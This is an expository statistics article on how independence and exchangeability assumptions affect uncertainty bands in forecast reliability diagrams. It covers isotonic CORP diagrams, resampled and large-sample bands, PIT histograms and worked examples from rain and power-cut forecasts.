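# Independence and Exchangeability Assumptions in Uncertainty Bands for Forecast Calibration

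## Forecast cases, calibration and the bands drawn around it

An uncertainty band for forecast calibration shows, on a plot of forecasts against outcomes, how far the observed frequencies can stray from the forecast probabilities by chance alone. Forecasters in meteorology, energy, economics and finance use such bands to judge whether a mismatch in their record is a fault in the forecasts or just noise. Most of the bands in common use rest on the assumption that the cases in the record are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. Records of daily weather or monthly inflation often don't fit that assumption.

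Suppose a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 100 days, and it rains on 62 of them. A forecast case is one forecast paired with its outcome, so this record holds 100 cases. The forecaster is calibrated (meteorologists usually say "reliable") if events occur as often as the forecasts say, which here means rain on 70% of such days in the long run. In a sample of 100 days, the count of wet days will vary by chance. If each day is an independent draw with a 70% chance of rain, the count has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6. A calibrated forecaster would then see 62 or fewer wet days about one time in twenty, so this record is some evidence of miscalibration, but not strong evidence.

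That result depends on treating each day as a "separate draw". Suppose instead that the 100 days are consecutive, in a town where rain follows a wet day 85% of the time and a dry day 35% of the time. Rain still falls on 70% of days overall, because 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7. But wet days now come in runs, a long dry spell can lower the count a lot, and the standard deviation rises to about 7.9. A count of 62 or fewer then occurs roughly one time in six, so 62 wet days are much weaker evidence against the same forecasts.

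### The reliability diagram

Most forecasters use many different probabilities, and the standard way to show their record is a reliability diagram, which plots observed event frequency against forecast probability. Under perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The observed frequencies estimate the conditional event probability, which is the true probability of the event among cases that received a given forecast value.

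If a forecaster says only 10%, 20% and so on, you can estimate calibration by counting how often the event happened at each value. If forecasts can take any value, few cases share the same forecast, so the traditional approach is to group them into bins. *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, uses ten bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

The choice of bins is arbitrary and can greatly change the diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one method's day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, although all used the same 92 cases from July to September 2016. Their replacement, CORP, uses isotonic regression instead of fixed bins. It picks the non-decreasing curve with the smallest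 sum of squared distances to the outcomes (1 for an event, 0 for no event).

The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds that curve, and it is simple enough to run by hand. It sorts the cases by forecast value and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with the average outcome of all the cases they cover. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease.

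| Forecast | Outcome | After first pooling | After second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values first drop between forecasts 0.3 and 0.4, from 1 to 0, so those two cases pool to 1/2. That creates a new drop, from 1/2 to 0 at forecast 0.6, so all three cases pool to 1/3, after which nothing decreases. Each flat stretch is a bin whose edges come from the data and whose height is the event frequency inside it.

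One of the methods at Niamey was the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ensemble, which runs 52 parallel forecasts and uses the share that predict rain as the probability of rain. PAV estimated the probability of rain at 12.5% for forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52 (17% to 38%), and at 48.1% for forecasts between 21/52 and 42/52 (40% to 81%). If these estimates are taken at face value, the ensemble predicted rain far too often.

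Isotonic regression assumes that a higher forecast never goes with a lower true probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that practitioners already dismiss decreasing stretches of the calibration curve as artifacts. The assumption seems fair for any forecaster with some skill.

### Forecasts of a whole distribution

A forecast of tomorrow's wind speed or next quarter's inflation often comes as a full probability distribution. The usual check evaluates the forecast distribution function F at the outcome Y, where F gives the forecast probability of an outcome at or below each value. The result, F(Y), is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecast put 80% of its probability below the observed wind speed, the PIT is 0.8. For a calibrated forecast with a continuous distribution, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, so the outcome should fall below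 the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on.

For ensemble forecasts, a rank histogram shows how often the outcome falls at each rank among the members. If the ensemble is calibrated, the histogram is flat on average. Nine members give ten possible ranks, so 200 cases would put an average of 20 in each bar. If the ranks were independent across cases, each bar would have a standard deviation of about 4.2, and a bar of 14 next to a bar of 27 would be unremarkable.

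*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) lists the standard interpretations of the shapes: a U means the ensemble spreads too little, a hump means it spreads too much, and a slope means it runs too high or too low.

A flat PIT histogram doesn't prove much by itself. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean drawn afresh from a standard normal. An ideal forecaster knew the mean every time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both produced flat histograms. A third forecaster, who picked at random among three biased assistants and was therefore wrong every time, produced a very nearly flat one.

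Flat ranks also don't guarantee that the share of ensemble members showing rain is a calibrated probability. This follows from an example in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026). If the chance of rain is 70% every day and ten ensemble members are drawn with that same chance, all ten will occasionally show rain. The share is then a forecast of 100%, but it rains on only 70% of those days.

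### Consistency bands and confidence bands

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, supplied the first widely used tool for judging how far from the diagonal is too far. Their method uses resampling to draw a bar at each bin that shows how likely the observed frequency is if the forecasts are calibrated. These bars are an example of a consistency band, the range around the diagonal in which the estimated curve would fall for a calibrated forecast. A confidence band is instead drawn around the estimated curve and is meant to contain the true curve at a stated rate. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a band contains the curve it is meant to contain.

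Under independence, the 90% consistency range for the 100 rain forecasts runs from about 62 to 78 wet days, so the observed 62 is right at the lower edge. The 90% confidence interval around the observed 62% runs from about 54% to 70%. Both results are borderline, but only the confidence interval shows how far off the forecasts might be, since the true chance of rain on those days could plausibly be as low as 54%.

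The difference matters most with little data. A consistency band from 20 cases is so wide that almost any forecaster stays inside it, which makes staying inside very weak evidence of calibration. Concluding that a forecast is close enough to calibrated requires a confidence band that lies near the diagonal.

A pointwise band has its stated coverage at each forecast value separately, while a simultaneous band has it for the whole curve at once. With ten bins, 90% pointwise bars and independent errors, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of staying inside all ten bars, so one point outside its bar is little evidence of miscalibration.

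*Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) states that its bars are pointwise. The coverage rates in the CORP paper are also a pointwise measure, because they are averages over forecast values. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simultaneous confidence band with guaranteed coverage in finite samples. The band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, and the guarantee assumes independent outcomes.

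### Three notions of calibration

"Calibrated" has so far meant one thing, but the literature uses it for at least three. In the town where rain follows wet days 85% of the time and dry days 35% of the time, consider three forecasters:

- Ada tosses a coin each morning and says 60% or 80%.
- Ben says 70% every day.
- Cleo says 85% after a wet day and 35% after a dry one.

Ada is calibrated overall because her forecasts average 70% and it rains on 70% of days. But when she says 80%, it rains only 70% of the time, so she is not calibrated given the forecast value. Ben is calibrated given the forecast value because he always gives the same forecast, and it matches how often it rains. Only Cleo is calibrated given past information, meaning her forecast equals the true conditional probability of rain given everything known when she issued it.

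In symbols, with p for the forecast and Y for the outcome (1 for rain), the conditions are

- overall: E[Y] = E[p];
- given the forecast value: P(Y = 1 | p) = p;
- given past information: pₜ = P(Yₜ = 1 | everything known at time t − L).

Here L is the lead time, the time from issuing a forecast to its outcome, counted in steps between successive forecasts.

A reliability diagram checks calibration given the forecast value, which statisticians call auto-calibration. Resin and colleagues consider it the strongest notion of calibration that involves only the forecast and the outcome. Several other notions, including uniformity of a suitably randomized PIT, are equivalent to it for yes-or-no events but not for continuous outcomes, as the earlier example of the climatological forecaster and its biased rival showed.

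Authors differ on whether "reliable" includes calibration given past information, which requires more than the forecasts and outcomes. Bröcker's definition includes it, while Pinson and colleagues use the word for a flat PIT distribution over the whole record. This difference explains much of the disagreement over whether calibrated forecasts have independent errors. Ben's errors run in streaks because he ignores wet spells, while Cleo has already used yesterday's weather, and her errors are uncorrelated from day to day.

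### What "independent" and "exchangeable" rule out

| Term | Meaning | Forecasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The outcome of one case gives no information about the outcome of another. | Rain in Niamey one August tells nobody anything about rain in Oslo in a March decades earlier. |
| Identically distributed | Every case follows the same joint distribution of forecast and outcome. | A forecaster has the same mix of forecasts and the same skill in every month. |
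| Exchangeable | Reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. | Fifty similar houses each get a forecast of a power cut in the same winter, and no house comes before another. |
| Serially dependent | Cases close in time depend on each other. | A wet Monday makes a wet Tuesday more likely. |
| Stationary | Statistical properties do not change over time. | A wind forecast has the same pattern of errors in any year, with no model upgrade in between. |
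| Ergodic | Long-run averages settle at their expected values. | A long enough rain record from one town gives the true frequency of rain there. |

Cases that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases are not always i.i.d., because exchangeability means only that their order doesn't matter. The order of the fifty houses is irrelevant, yet a harsh winter cuts the power in many of them together, so a band computed as if they were independent draws would be too narrow.

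The town's weather, by contrast, is stationary and ergodic, so a long record reveals the true frequency of rain. But the days are neither independent nor exchangeable, because shuffling them would break up the wet spells. Much of the statistical theory for dependent data starts from stationarity and ergodicity because these assumptions are weak enough to be believable for a weather series but strong enough to let averages converge.

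### The assumption behind the usual bands

CORP extended the consistency bars of Bröcker and Smith to isotonic regression, added confidence bands, and offered large-sample theory as an alternative to resampling. Dimitriadis and colleagues write in the CORP paper that both resampling and the large-sample theory assume "independent, or at least exchangeable, forecast cases", which may or may not hold in practice, and they ask for follow-up work on dependent data. The issue already arises in their main example, the Niamey record, which has 92 cases from one place in one rainy season, as many as there are days from July to September.

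Pinson and colleagues had raised the objection more sharply a decade earlier. They called it a "fallacy" that the PIT values of reliable forecasts should be i.i.d., since reliability requires uniformity but not independence. They were more lenient about yes-or-no events, arguing that cases with similar forecast probabilities may be scattered thinly and at random over the record, and that treating them as independent might then be acceptable.

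That concession holds for only some forecasters. Cleo switches between two values as the weather changes. Ben puts all consecutive days into the same bin, so none are scattered. Isotonic regression can have the same effect because it pools wide ranges of forecasts. The flat stretch at Niamey from 40% to 81% could easily include several days of the same wet spell.

According to Bröcker, every test of rank histogram flatness proposed before his own also treated the ranks as independent, which in general they are not.

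The request in the CORP paper is still largely unanswered for isotonic estimates. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, write that the large-sample behaviour of isotonic recalibration remains unclear, particularly for time series, and give this as one reason for fitting a straight line instead.

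## Resampled bands and what they assume about forecast cases

A resampled band comes from simulating a forecaster who is calibrated by construction. A program generates many records for this forecaster, draws a reliability diagram for each, and marks the range where most of the diagrams fall. The width of that range depends on how the program generates the outcomes. Standard programs generate each outcome independently, which assumes that the forecast cases are unrelated.

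### Consistency resampling with bins

An R function, documented under the title *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, implements the method of Bröcker and Smith for diagrams with bins. Given n forecasts, it

1. draws n forecast values at random, with replacement, from those the forecaster issued;
2. draws an outcome for each value, an event with the forecast probability, independently of every other draw;
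3. sorts the new cases into the bins and computes the event frequency in each;
4. repeats this 500 times and keeps, for each bin, the range that holds the middle 95% of the frequencies.

The user can change the defaults of 500 and 95%. The four steps do not use the observed outcomes. These only supply the points that are compared with the bars at the end, so even obvious clusters of events in the record cannot widen the bars.

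Redrawing the forecast values lets the number of cases in a bin vary, as it would in a different year of forecasts. It also treats the values as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Real forecasts often come in runs, such as a week of high rain probabilities and then a dry week of low ones, so bin counts vary more in reality than in the resamples. This usually has little effect on the bar's width. If 20 of 100 forecasts fall in a bin, letting that count vary widens the bar by only about 2%, so a poor estimate of the variation changes the bar only slightly. Sparse bins are less straightforward because they can be empty in some resamples. A bin with 2 of the 100 forecasts is empty in about 13% of resamples, and the code leaves those resamples out of that bin's percentiles.

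The independent draw of outcomes has much larger consequences. Write eᵢ = Yᵢ − pᵢ for the error in case i, where pᵢ is the forecast and Yᵢ is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The variance of the summed errors in a bin is

Var(Σ eᵢ) = Σ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of cases in the bin. Calibration given the forecast value fixes the mean of each error at zero and its variance at pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It does not restrict the covariances, and the resampling sets them all to zero. The bar is therefore centred in the right place for any forecaster who is calibrated in this sense, but its length is right only if the covariances cancel or vanish. For Ben, with his constant 70%, the resampling gives the 100-day count a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of the true 7.9.

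A subtler mismatch arises for forecasters who use past outcomes. A resample fixes all the forecasts before any outcomes, so no forecast can respond to an earlier outcome. Cleo's forecasts always do, since she says 85% only if it rained the day before. The resampled spread is still about right for her because her errors are uncorrelated from day to day.

The last two steps add no assumption about the cases. Sorting into bins is arithmetic, and percentiles only summarise what the earlier draws produced.

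### The isotonic versions in CORP

The CORP package of Dimitriadis and colleagues follows the same scheme. Its code (*R/region_method.R*) resamples the forecasts with replacement, draws outcomes independently, and fits a new isotonic curve to each simulated data set.

The six-case record from the PAV example in the previous section can show one round. Suppose the redraw picks the forecast 0.1 once, 0.3 twice, 0.6 once and 0.9 twice, and the random draws then give these outcomes:

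| Redrawn forecast | Drawn outcome | PAV estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

When two cases share a forecast, the code puts the event before the non-event, which forces PAV to pool them into one estimate. The original forecasts 0.4 and 0.7 are missing from this round, so the code interpolates linearly between the neighbouring estimates, giving 1/3 at 0.4 and 5/9 at 0.7. After many rounds, each original forecast has many curve values, and their 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of the 90% band.

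For a consistency band, the code draws the outcomes in each round from the original forecast probabilities. The only change for a confidence band is that the code draws them from the PAV-calibrated probabilities. A case with forecast 0.6 then has an event with probability 1/3, its PAV estimate in the original record. As a result, the resampled curves scatter around the estimated curve rather than the diagonal.

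Drawing from the estimate brings in a second assumption, that the fitted curve is close enough to the true one to take its place. In small records this can go badly wrong at the ends. PAV gave the forecast 0.1 an estimate of 0 and the forecast 0.9 an estimate of 1, on the strength of one case each. Every resample then repeats those values, and the raw percentiles have no width at all there, as if one case had settled the matter. (The package passes its limits through a correction function before it reports them.)

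The bootstrap may also be unreliable for monotone curves, even when the cases are independent. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe showed in 2010 that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for the Grenander estimator, a monotone density estimate closely related to isotonic regression. Consistency bands avoid this problem because their samples are drawn from the diagonal, a known smooth curve.

Another common bootstrap for confidence bands resamples forecasts paired with their observed outcomes. It uses the real outcomes, but it draws the pairs individually and at random, so it also breaks up a wet spell that lasted ten consecutive days. To account for such dependence between days, other methods resample whole stretches of the record or simulate the dependence.

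### What the coverage simulation tested

Dimitriadis and colleagues checked their bands in a simulation with 1,000 replicates per setting. They drew forecast values from three distributions:

- a uniform one;
- one whose density rises in a straight line from 0.4 at forecast 0 to 1.6 at forecast 1;
- a mixture with three quarters of its weight on a Beta(1, 10) distribution, which favours low probabilities, and the rest uniform.

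In some settings the forecasts could take any value, and in others only 10, 20 or 50 distinct values. Each outcome was an independent draw with the forecast probability. The 90% bands had coverage that was "generally accurate, or slightly conservative, especially in large samples", and further simulations based on data from meteorology, astrophysics, social science and economics gave similar results.

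This is good evidence that the computations work. With 1,000 replicates, the estimated coverage at a single forecast value has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a serious error in the percentiles or in the large-sample formulas the package uses for big records would probably have shown up. But the results average over forecast values, so high coverage at one value could mask low coverage at another.

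The design cannot reveal a failure under dependence, because every replicate is a simple random sample, drawn the same way as the resamples used to build the band. Testing for such a failure would require simulating dependent outcomes, such as those from the town with wet spells. The main design also tests the confidence bands only partly, because all its forecasters are calibrated and the true curve is therefore always the diagonal. People usually want a confidence band when they suspect that the curve lies off the diagonal.

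### The Niamey record

The 92 cases from Niamey are consecutive days, according to the data set's help page, R Documentation's *Precipitation forecasts and observations at Niamey, Niger in July to September 2016*. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the CORP paper, reported 86 cases. Each case has a date, four forecast probabilities and the observed outcome. The package uses resampling by default for records this short, so each simulated season at Niamey consists of 92 independent draws.

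The resampling does not use the dates. If you shuffled the 92 days, the isotonic curve and the band would stay the same, apart from random noise in the band's draws. A real rainy season can have a wet week followed by a dry one, but in the resampled seasons such spells arise only by chance. If the forecasts don't predict the spells, the errors within a spell are in the same direction, and the band is too narrow.

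How much this affects the verdict on the forecasts depends on the size of the miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues measure it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Their miscalibration component is how much the score falls when PAV-calibrated probabilities replace the original ones.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration component |
|---|---|---|
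| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 |
| Climatological reference | 0.234 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 |

A calibrated forecaster would also have a positive component, because PAV fits some of the noise in any finite record. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the corrected ensemble and the logistic regression, whose components are 0.018 and 0.017, "quite well calibrated".

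The raw ensemble's miscalibration of 0.066 is three to four times as large as that of the other forecasts. It looks real, because all four forecasts were for the same 92 days. If a dry season had caused most of it, the other three should show something similar, and they don't. Dependence between days could still explain part of it, since a run of unexpectedly dry days would make any forecaster's rain probabilities look too high. A band built from independent draws would probably overstate how certain it is that the ensemble is miscalibrated.

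### Bands for real-valued forecasts

Numerical outcomes such as inflation and wind speed need different resamples from yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extended the CORP diagram to numerical outcomes. Their diagrams can compare the forecast mean, a forecast quantile, or the forecast probability of staying below a threshold with its isotonic estimate. For the bands on these diagrams, they keep the issued forecasts fixed and redraw only the outcomes. They also give bands for two simpler diagrams that check the forecast distributions over the whole record.

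| Diagram | What the program draws | What this requires of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, mean or quantile, with full forecast distributions | One outcome from each forecast distribution | Independent outcomes, and forecast distributions that are right as a whole |
| Mean or quantile, with single-number forecasts only | An error from the pool of observed errors, added to each forecast | Exchangeable errors that are independent of the forecasts |
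| PIT | n independent uniform numbers | Independent PIT values |
| Marginal (observed against average forecast frequency below each value) | n outcomes from the average of all the forecast distributions | Independent outcomes that all follow one distribution |

Drawing outcomes from the full forecast distributions can mislead someone who only wants to check the mean. Suppose a forecaster always gets the mean right but gives a standard deviation half the true one. The resampled outcomes then scatter half as much as real ones, and a nominal 90% range for the average error covers it only about 59% of the time. The means would look wrong in the diagram, although only the spread is. Gneiting and Resin point out this problem and offer the method based on observed errors as an alternative.

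That method works on the errors rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ, where xᵢ is the forecast and yᵢ the outcome. It first finds the constant c that, added to every forecast, would make the forecasts right overall. For mean forecasts, c is the average error. It then draws errors from the pool with replacement and sets each new outcome to xᵢ plus the drawn error minus c. This assumes that errors are equally large whether the forecast is high or low. That is clearly false for wind power, because output can't fall below zero or exceed full capacity, and errors shrink near both limits. Gneiting and Resin call the procedure "crude" but think it useful for visual checks.

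The marginal band is conservative if the cases are independent. For example, if 50 forecasts give a 10% chance of staying below a threshold and another 50 give a 90% chance, the number of cases that stay below it has a standard deviation of 3 when outcomes are independent. Drawing every outcome from the average forecast of 50% instead gives a standard deviation of 5, so the band is wider than it needs to be.

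PIT bands depend only on the number of cases, n, not on the forecasts or outcomes. The PIT diagram plots the share of PIT values at or below each level from 0 to 1. To compute the band, the program repeatedly draws n independent uniform numbers and calculates the same shares for each draw. Every forecaster with 400 cases therefore gets the same 90% band, which runs from about 0.46 to 0.54 at the midpoint. Pinson and colleagues' objection applies fully here, because calibration over the whole record makes the PIT values uniform but not necessarily independent.

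Gneiting and Resin examined the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts, issued since 2004. One quarter ahead, the PIT diagram strayed outside its 90% band in places, and so did the autocorrelations of the PIT values, which measure how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. But if the PIT values are autocorrelated, the band around the PIT diagram is unreliable, because the program built it from independent draws. The diagram might have left its band because the forecast probabilities didn't match the observed frequencies, because inflation surprises persisted over several quarters, or both. Persistent surprises would also be a fault in a one-quarter-ahead forecast, but not the fault the diagram is supposed to detect.

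The same resamples can be used to test calibration. The program computes the miscalibration component for each of m resamples and counts the number r that are no larger than the observed one. The p-value is 1 − r/(m + 1), so with 999 resamples, of which 989 are no larger, it is 0.011. If the resamples omit covariance between forecast cases, the p-value does not account for it either. Gneiting and Resin discuss tests only for independent, identically distributed data and refer readers with dependent samples to other work.

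### Whether exchangeability is enough

Exchangeability is the weaker of the two conditions that Dimitriadis and colleagues name for their bands. It isn't enough if the band is supposed to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve can stray from the diagonal, even though it seems plausible for the many collections of cases that have no natural order.

The example of similar houses that share a winter shows how badly the band can fail. Suppose there are 100 houses, and in autumn a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of a power cut. Half of all winters are mild and half are harsh, and nobody can tell in autumn which is coming. Each house has a 30% chance of a cut in a mild winter and a 70% chance in a harsh one. Given the type of winter, the houses lose power independently.

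The cases are exchangeable, and the forecast of 0.5 is right on average because mild and harsh winters are equally likely and give cut probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The forecast is also calibrated given past information, because the forecaster issues all 100 forecasts before any outcome is known. Yet the usual 90% band, from 42 to 58 cuts, almost never contains the count. A mild winter brings about 30 cuts with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 42 or more is very unlikely. A harsh winter brings about 70 with the same standard deviation, so 58 or fewer is just as unlikely.

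| Number of houses | Usual 90% band | Chance that the count is inside, if cases are independent | Chance with a hidden rate of 0.3 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 98% | 85% |
| 30 | 11 to 19 | 90% | 27% |
| 100 | 42 to 58 | 91% | 0.7% |

Adding houses makes the band's coverage worse, because the band narrows around 50% while the observed share of houses with a cut settles at 30% or 70%. For 100 houses, a band with correct coverage would run from 24 to 76, and the counts inside it would cluster near 30 and 70, with almost none in between.

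A theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 explains why this can happen with any exchangeable cases. It says that an endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes behaves as if nature first drew a rate θ at random, once, and then drew every outcome independently with probability θ. In symbols, the probability of any particular list of n outcomes with s events is

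P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dG(θ),

where G is the distribution of the hidden rate. If every forecast is p, calibration requires only that θ equals p on average. The variance of the observed frequency is then

p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) Var(θ).

The usual band includes only the first term. In the example, the first term is 0.0025 and the second is 0.0396, so the true standard deviation is about 0.205, about four times the 0.05 used for the band. Var(θ) is zero only if the rate is certain, which makes the outcomes independent. So for an infinite sequence with a single forecast value, the usual band is correct under exchangeability only if the outcomes are also independent.

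The same reasoning applies to forecasts that take many values. By de Finetti's theorem, the cases behave as if a joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, including a calibration curve, were drawn first and the cases were then drawn independently from it. At each forecast value, a calibrated forecaster's curves need only average to the diagonal, weighted by how often each curve occurs with that value. A consistency band for such a forecaster should therefore include the variation between curves as well as the scatter around each one.

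Bands for finite collections can also be too wide. Suppose someone gives each of 100 companies a 50% chance of finishing the year in the top half of the group by sales. The cases are exchangeable, but exactly 50 companies will succeed. The count has no variance, so a band from 42 to 58 is far too wide. Once 50 companies have made the top half, no others can, so the sequence can't be extended and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply.

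### Judging the forecaster or the winter

One could argue that the usual band worked correctly in the power-cut example. In a harsh winter, every house had a 70% risk of losing power, but the forecasts were 50%. Given the type of winter, the cases are independent and the forecasts are wrong, and the band detects this more than 99% of the time. A confidence band also does well on this reading. If 68 houses lose power, the 90% interval runs from about 60% to 76%, which includes the true rate of 70% for that winter. Exchangeable cases may be good enough for the CORP bands in this sense, because the bands assess the forecasts against the rate that actually held.

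I think the reply is correct, but it is about the winter, and most people who draw a reliability diagram want to know about the forecaster.

Whether a forecaster should act on the usual band's verdict depends on whether future cases will share the hidden rate of the past ones. Suppose that after one harsh winter the forecaster raises every forecast to 70%. If the next winter is a fresh draw, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29. If every later winter has the same 70% rate, it improves to 0.21.

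One winter's data look exactly like 100 independent cases with a rate of 70%, so no test on those houses could show whether the rate varies between winters. Measuring that variation requires more winters, and each counts as roughly one observation, however many houses it includes. Wet spells are easier to deal with because they leave a visible pattern in a long enough record.

The timing of the forecasts also matters, because if the houses' winters came one after another, all with the same hidden rate, a forecaster could learn that rate. After seven cuts in the first ten houses, the chance that the rate is 70% would be about 97%, and the right forecast for the next house would be 69%. A forecaster who kept saying 50% would no longer be calibrated given past information.

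Niamey's record covers a single rainy season, and that season could have its own hidden rate. This would affect the climatological reference most of the four forecasts, because it relies on how often it rained in earlier years. In a season that is wetter than usual throughout, its probabilities would be too low on most days, even if they were right on average over many seasons. The 92 days of 2016 cannot show how often such seasons occur.

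Shared errors cause the same trouble for real-valued forecasts. Suppose 100 temperature forecasts share one hidden error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each also has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The total errors are exchangeable. Gneiting and Resin's method subtracts the average error from each forecast's error before resampling, which removes the shared part. The resulting 90% range for the average error is about ±0.16 degrees, but the actual average falls inside it only about 13% of the time.

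Exchangeable errors are enough for a narrower check, though. Suppose the analyst subtracts the average error from the observed outcomes too, and shuffles the errors among the cases instead of drawing them with replacement. Any error common to all the cases then cancels. If the errors are exchangeable whatever the forecasts were, every shuffle is as likely as the observed arrangement, so the band is valid without independence. The analyst can use it to check whether high forecasts have different errors from low ones, but not whether the forecasts as a whole run too high or too low, because the subtraction removes that information.

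### Exchangeable ensemble members

Meteorologists also call the members of an ensemble "exchangeable", which is a different property from exchangeability of cases. Members are exchangeable if swapping their labels within one forecast changes nothing, as when they are runs of the same model from randomly perturbed starting points. Pinson and colleagues use this property to turn an ensemble into a forecast distribution. They sort the J members and treat the jth smallest as the quantile at level j/(J + 1), so the third smallest of nine members becomes the 30% quantile.

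If the outcome is also exchangeable with the ensemble members, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the rank histogram is flat on average. This assumption applies to each forecast case separately, so Tuesday's rank could still depend on Monday's in any way.

In the earlier example of 200 cases with nine members, suppose the weather changes only every second day, so each rank occurs twice in a row. The members are as exchangeable as before, and each bar still averages 20. But the record now holds only 100 separate ranks, and the standard deviation of a bar rises from 4.2 to 6. A bar of 30 is then 1.7 standard deviations above its average, rather than the 2.4 implied by a band that assumes independent ranks.

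## Large-sample bands and where independence enters

Resampling becomes slow for large records because every simulated record needs its own isotonic fit, so for large samples the CORP software computes its consistency bands from formulas for how the estimated curve scatters around the true one. It has one formula for forecasts limited to a few probabilities and another for forecasts that can take any value. Both treat the cases as independent, but dependence affects them very differently.

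### A few distinct forecast values

Suppose a forecaster uses only ten probabilities. In a long enough record, the event frequencies at the ten values are so accurate that they already increase from one value to the next, and PAV has nothing to pool. The CORP estimate at forecast x is then simply the event frequency among the cases with that forecast. Write p(x) for the conditional event probability and q(x) for the share of forecasts equal to x. As the number of cases n grows,

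√n × (estimate − p(x)) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance p(x)(1 − p(x)) / q(x).

Dimitriadis and colleagues take this limit from work by El Barmi and Mukerjee. If two neighbouring forecast values have the same true probability, PAV still pools them in some samples however large n is, and the limit can be a mixture of normals. This can't happen if the forecaster is calibrated, because then p(x) = x.

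The 90% consistency band at x therefore extends 1.645 × √(x(1 − x) / (n q(x))) on either side of the diagonal. If 1,000 of 10,000 forecasts are 50%, the band at 50% extends 2.6 percentage points each way. Halving that distance takes four times as many cases.

### Forecasts that can take any value

If no two forecasts are equal, PAV has to pool neighbouring cases to estimate a frequency. Wider groups average out more noise, but they mix cases with different true probabilities. When n forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a group of width w has about nw cases, so its noise is roughly 1/√(nw), while the true probability varies by about w across the group. The two errors balance when w is about n^(−1/3), and the total error is then also about n^(−1/3).

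PAV produces groups of about this width without tuning. The earlier version of Dimitriadis and colleagues' CORP paper shows that a binned diagram reaches the same rate only if the number of bins grows like n^(1/3). With a fixed number of bins, the estimates generally keep a bias that more data cannot remove.

The exact limit comes from a theorem that F. T. Wright published in 1981. A plot of the running total of events, with the cases sorted by forecast, helps explain the limit. The PAV estimates are the slopes of the highest convex curve that stays on or below this plot. In the six-case record from the PAV example, the running total goes 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, and the slopes are 0, then 1/3 three times, then 1 twice.

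Near any forecast x, a rising true curve bends this plot into a parabola, and the errors add a random walk on top. In large samples the walk looks like Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose successive steps are independent and normal. The result is

n^(1/3) × (estimate − p(x)) → (4 p(x)(1 − p(x)) p′(x) / h(x))^(1/3) × Z,

where p′(x) is the slope of the true curve and h(x) is the density of forecasts at x. The random variable Z follows Chernoff's distribution, which describes where Brownian motion minus the parabola t² reaches its highest point. It is symmetric around zero, and 90% of its values lie within ±0.845.

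For a calibrated forecaster, the slope is 1. With 10,000 evenly spread forecasts, the 90% band at a forecast probability of 50% extends 3.9 percentage points on either side of the diagonal. Halving the band's width requires eight times as many forecasts.

The formula requires the true curve to be smooth with a strictly positive slope at x, and the forecasts to have positive density there. Where the curve is flat, the formula gives a band of zero width, which is wrong because the estimate still has error. That error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), but the rate depends on how flat the curve is, which nobody knows in advance.

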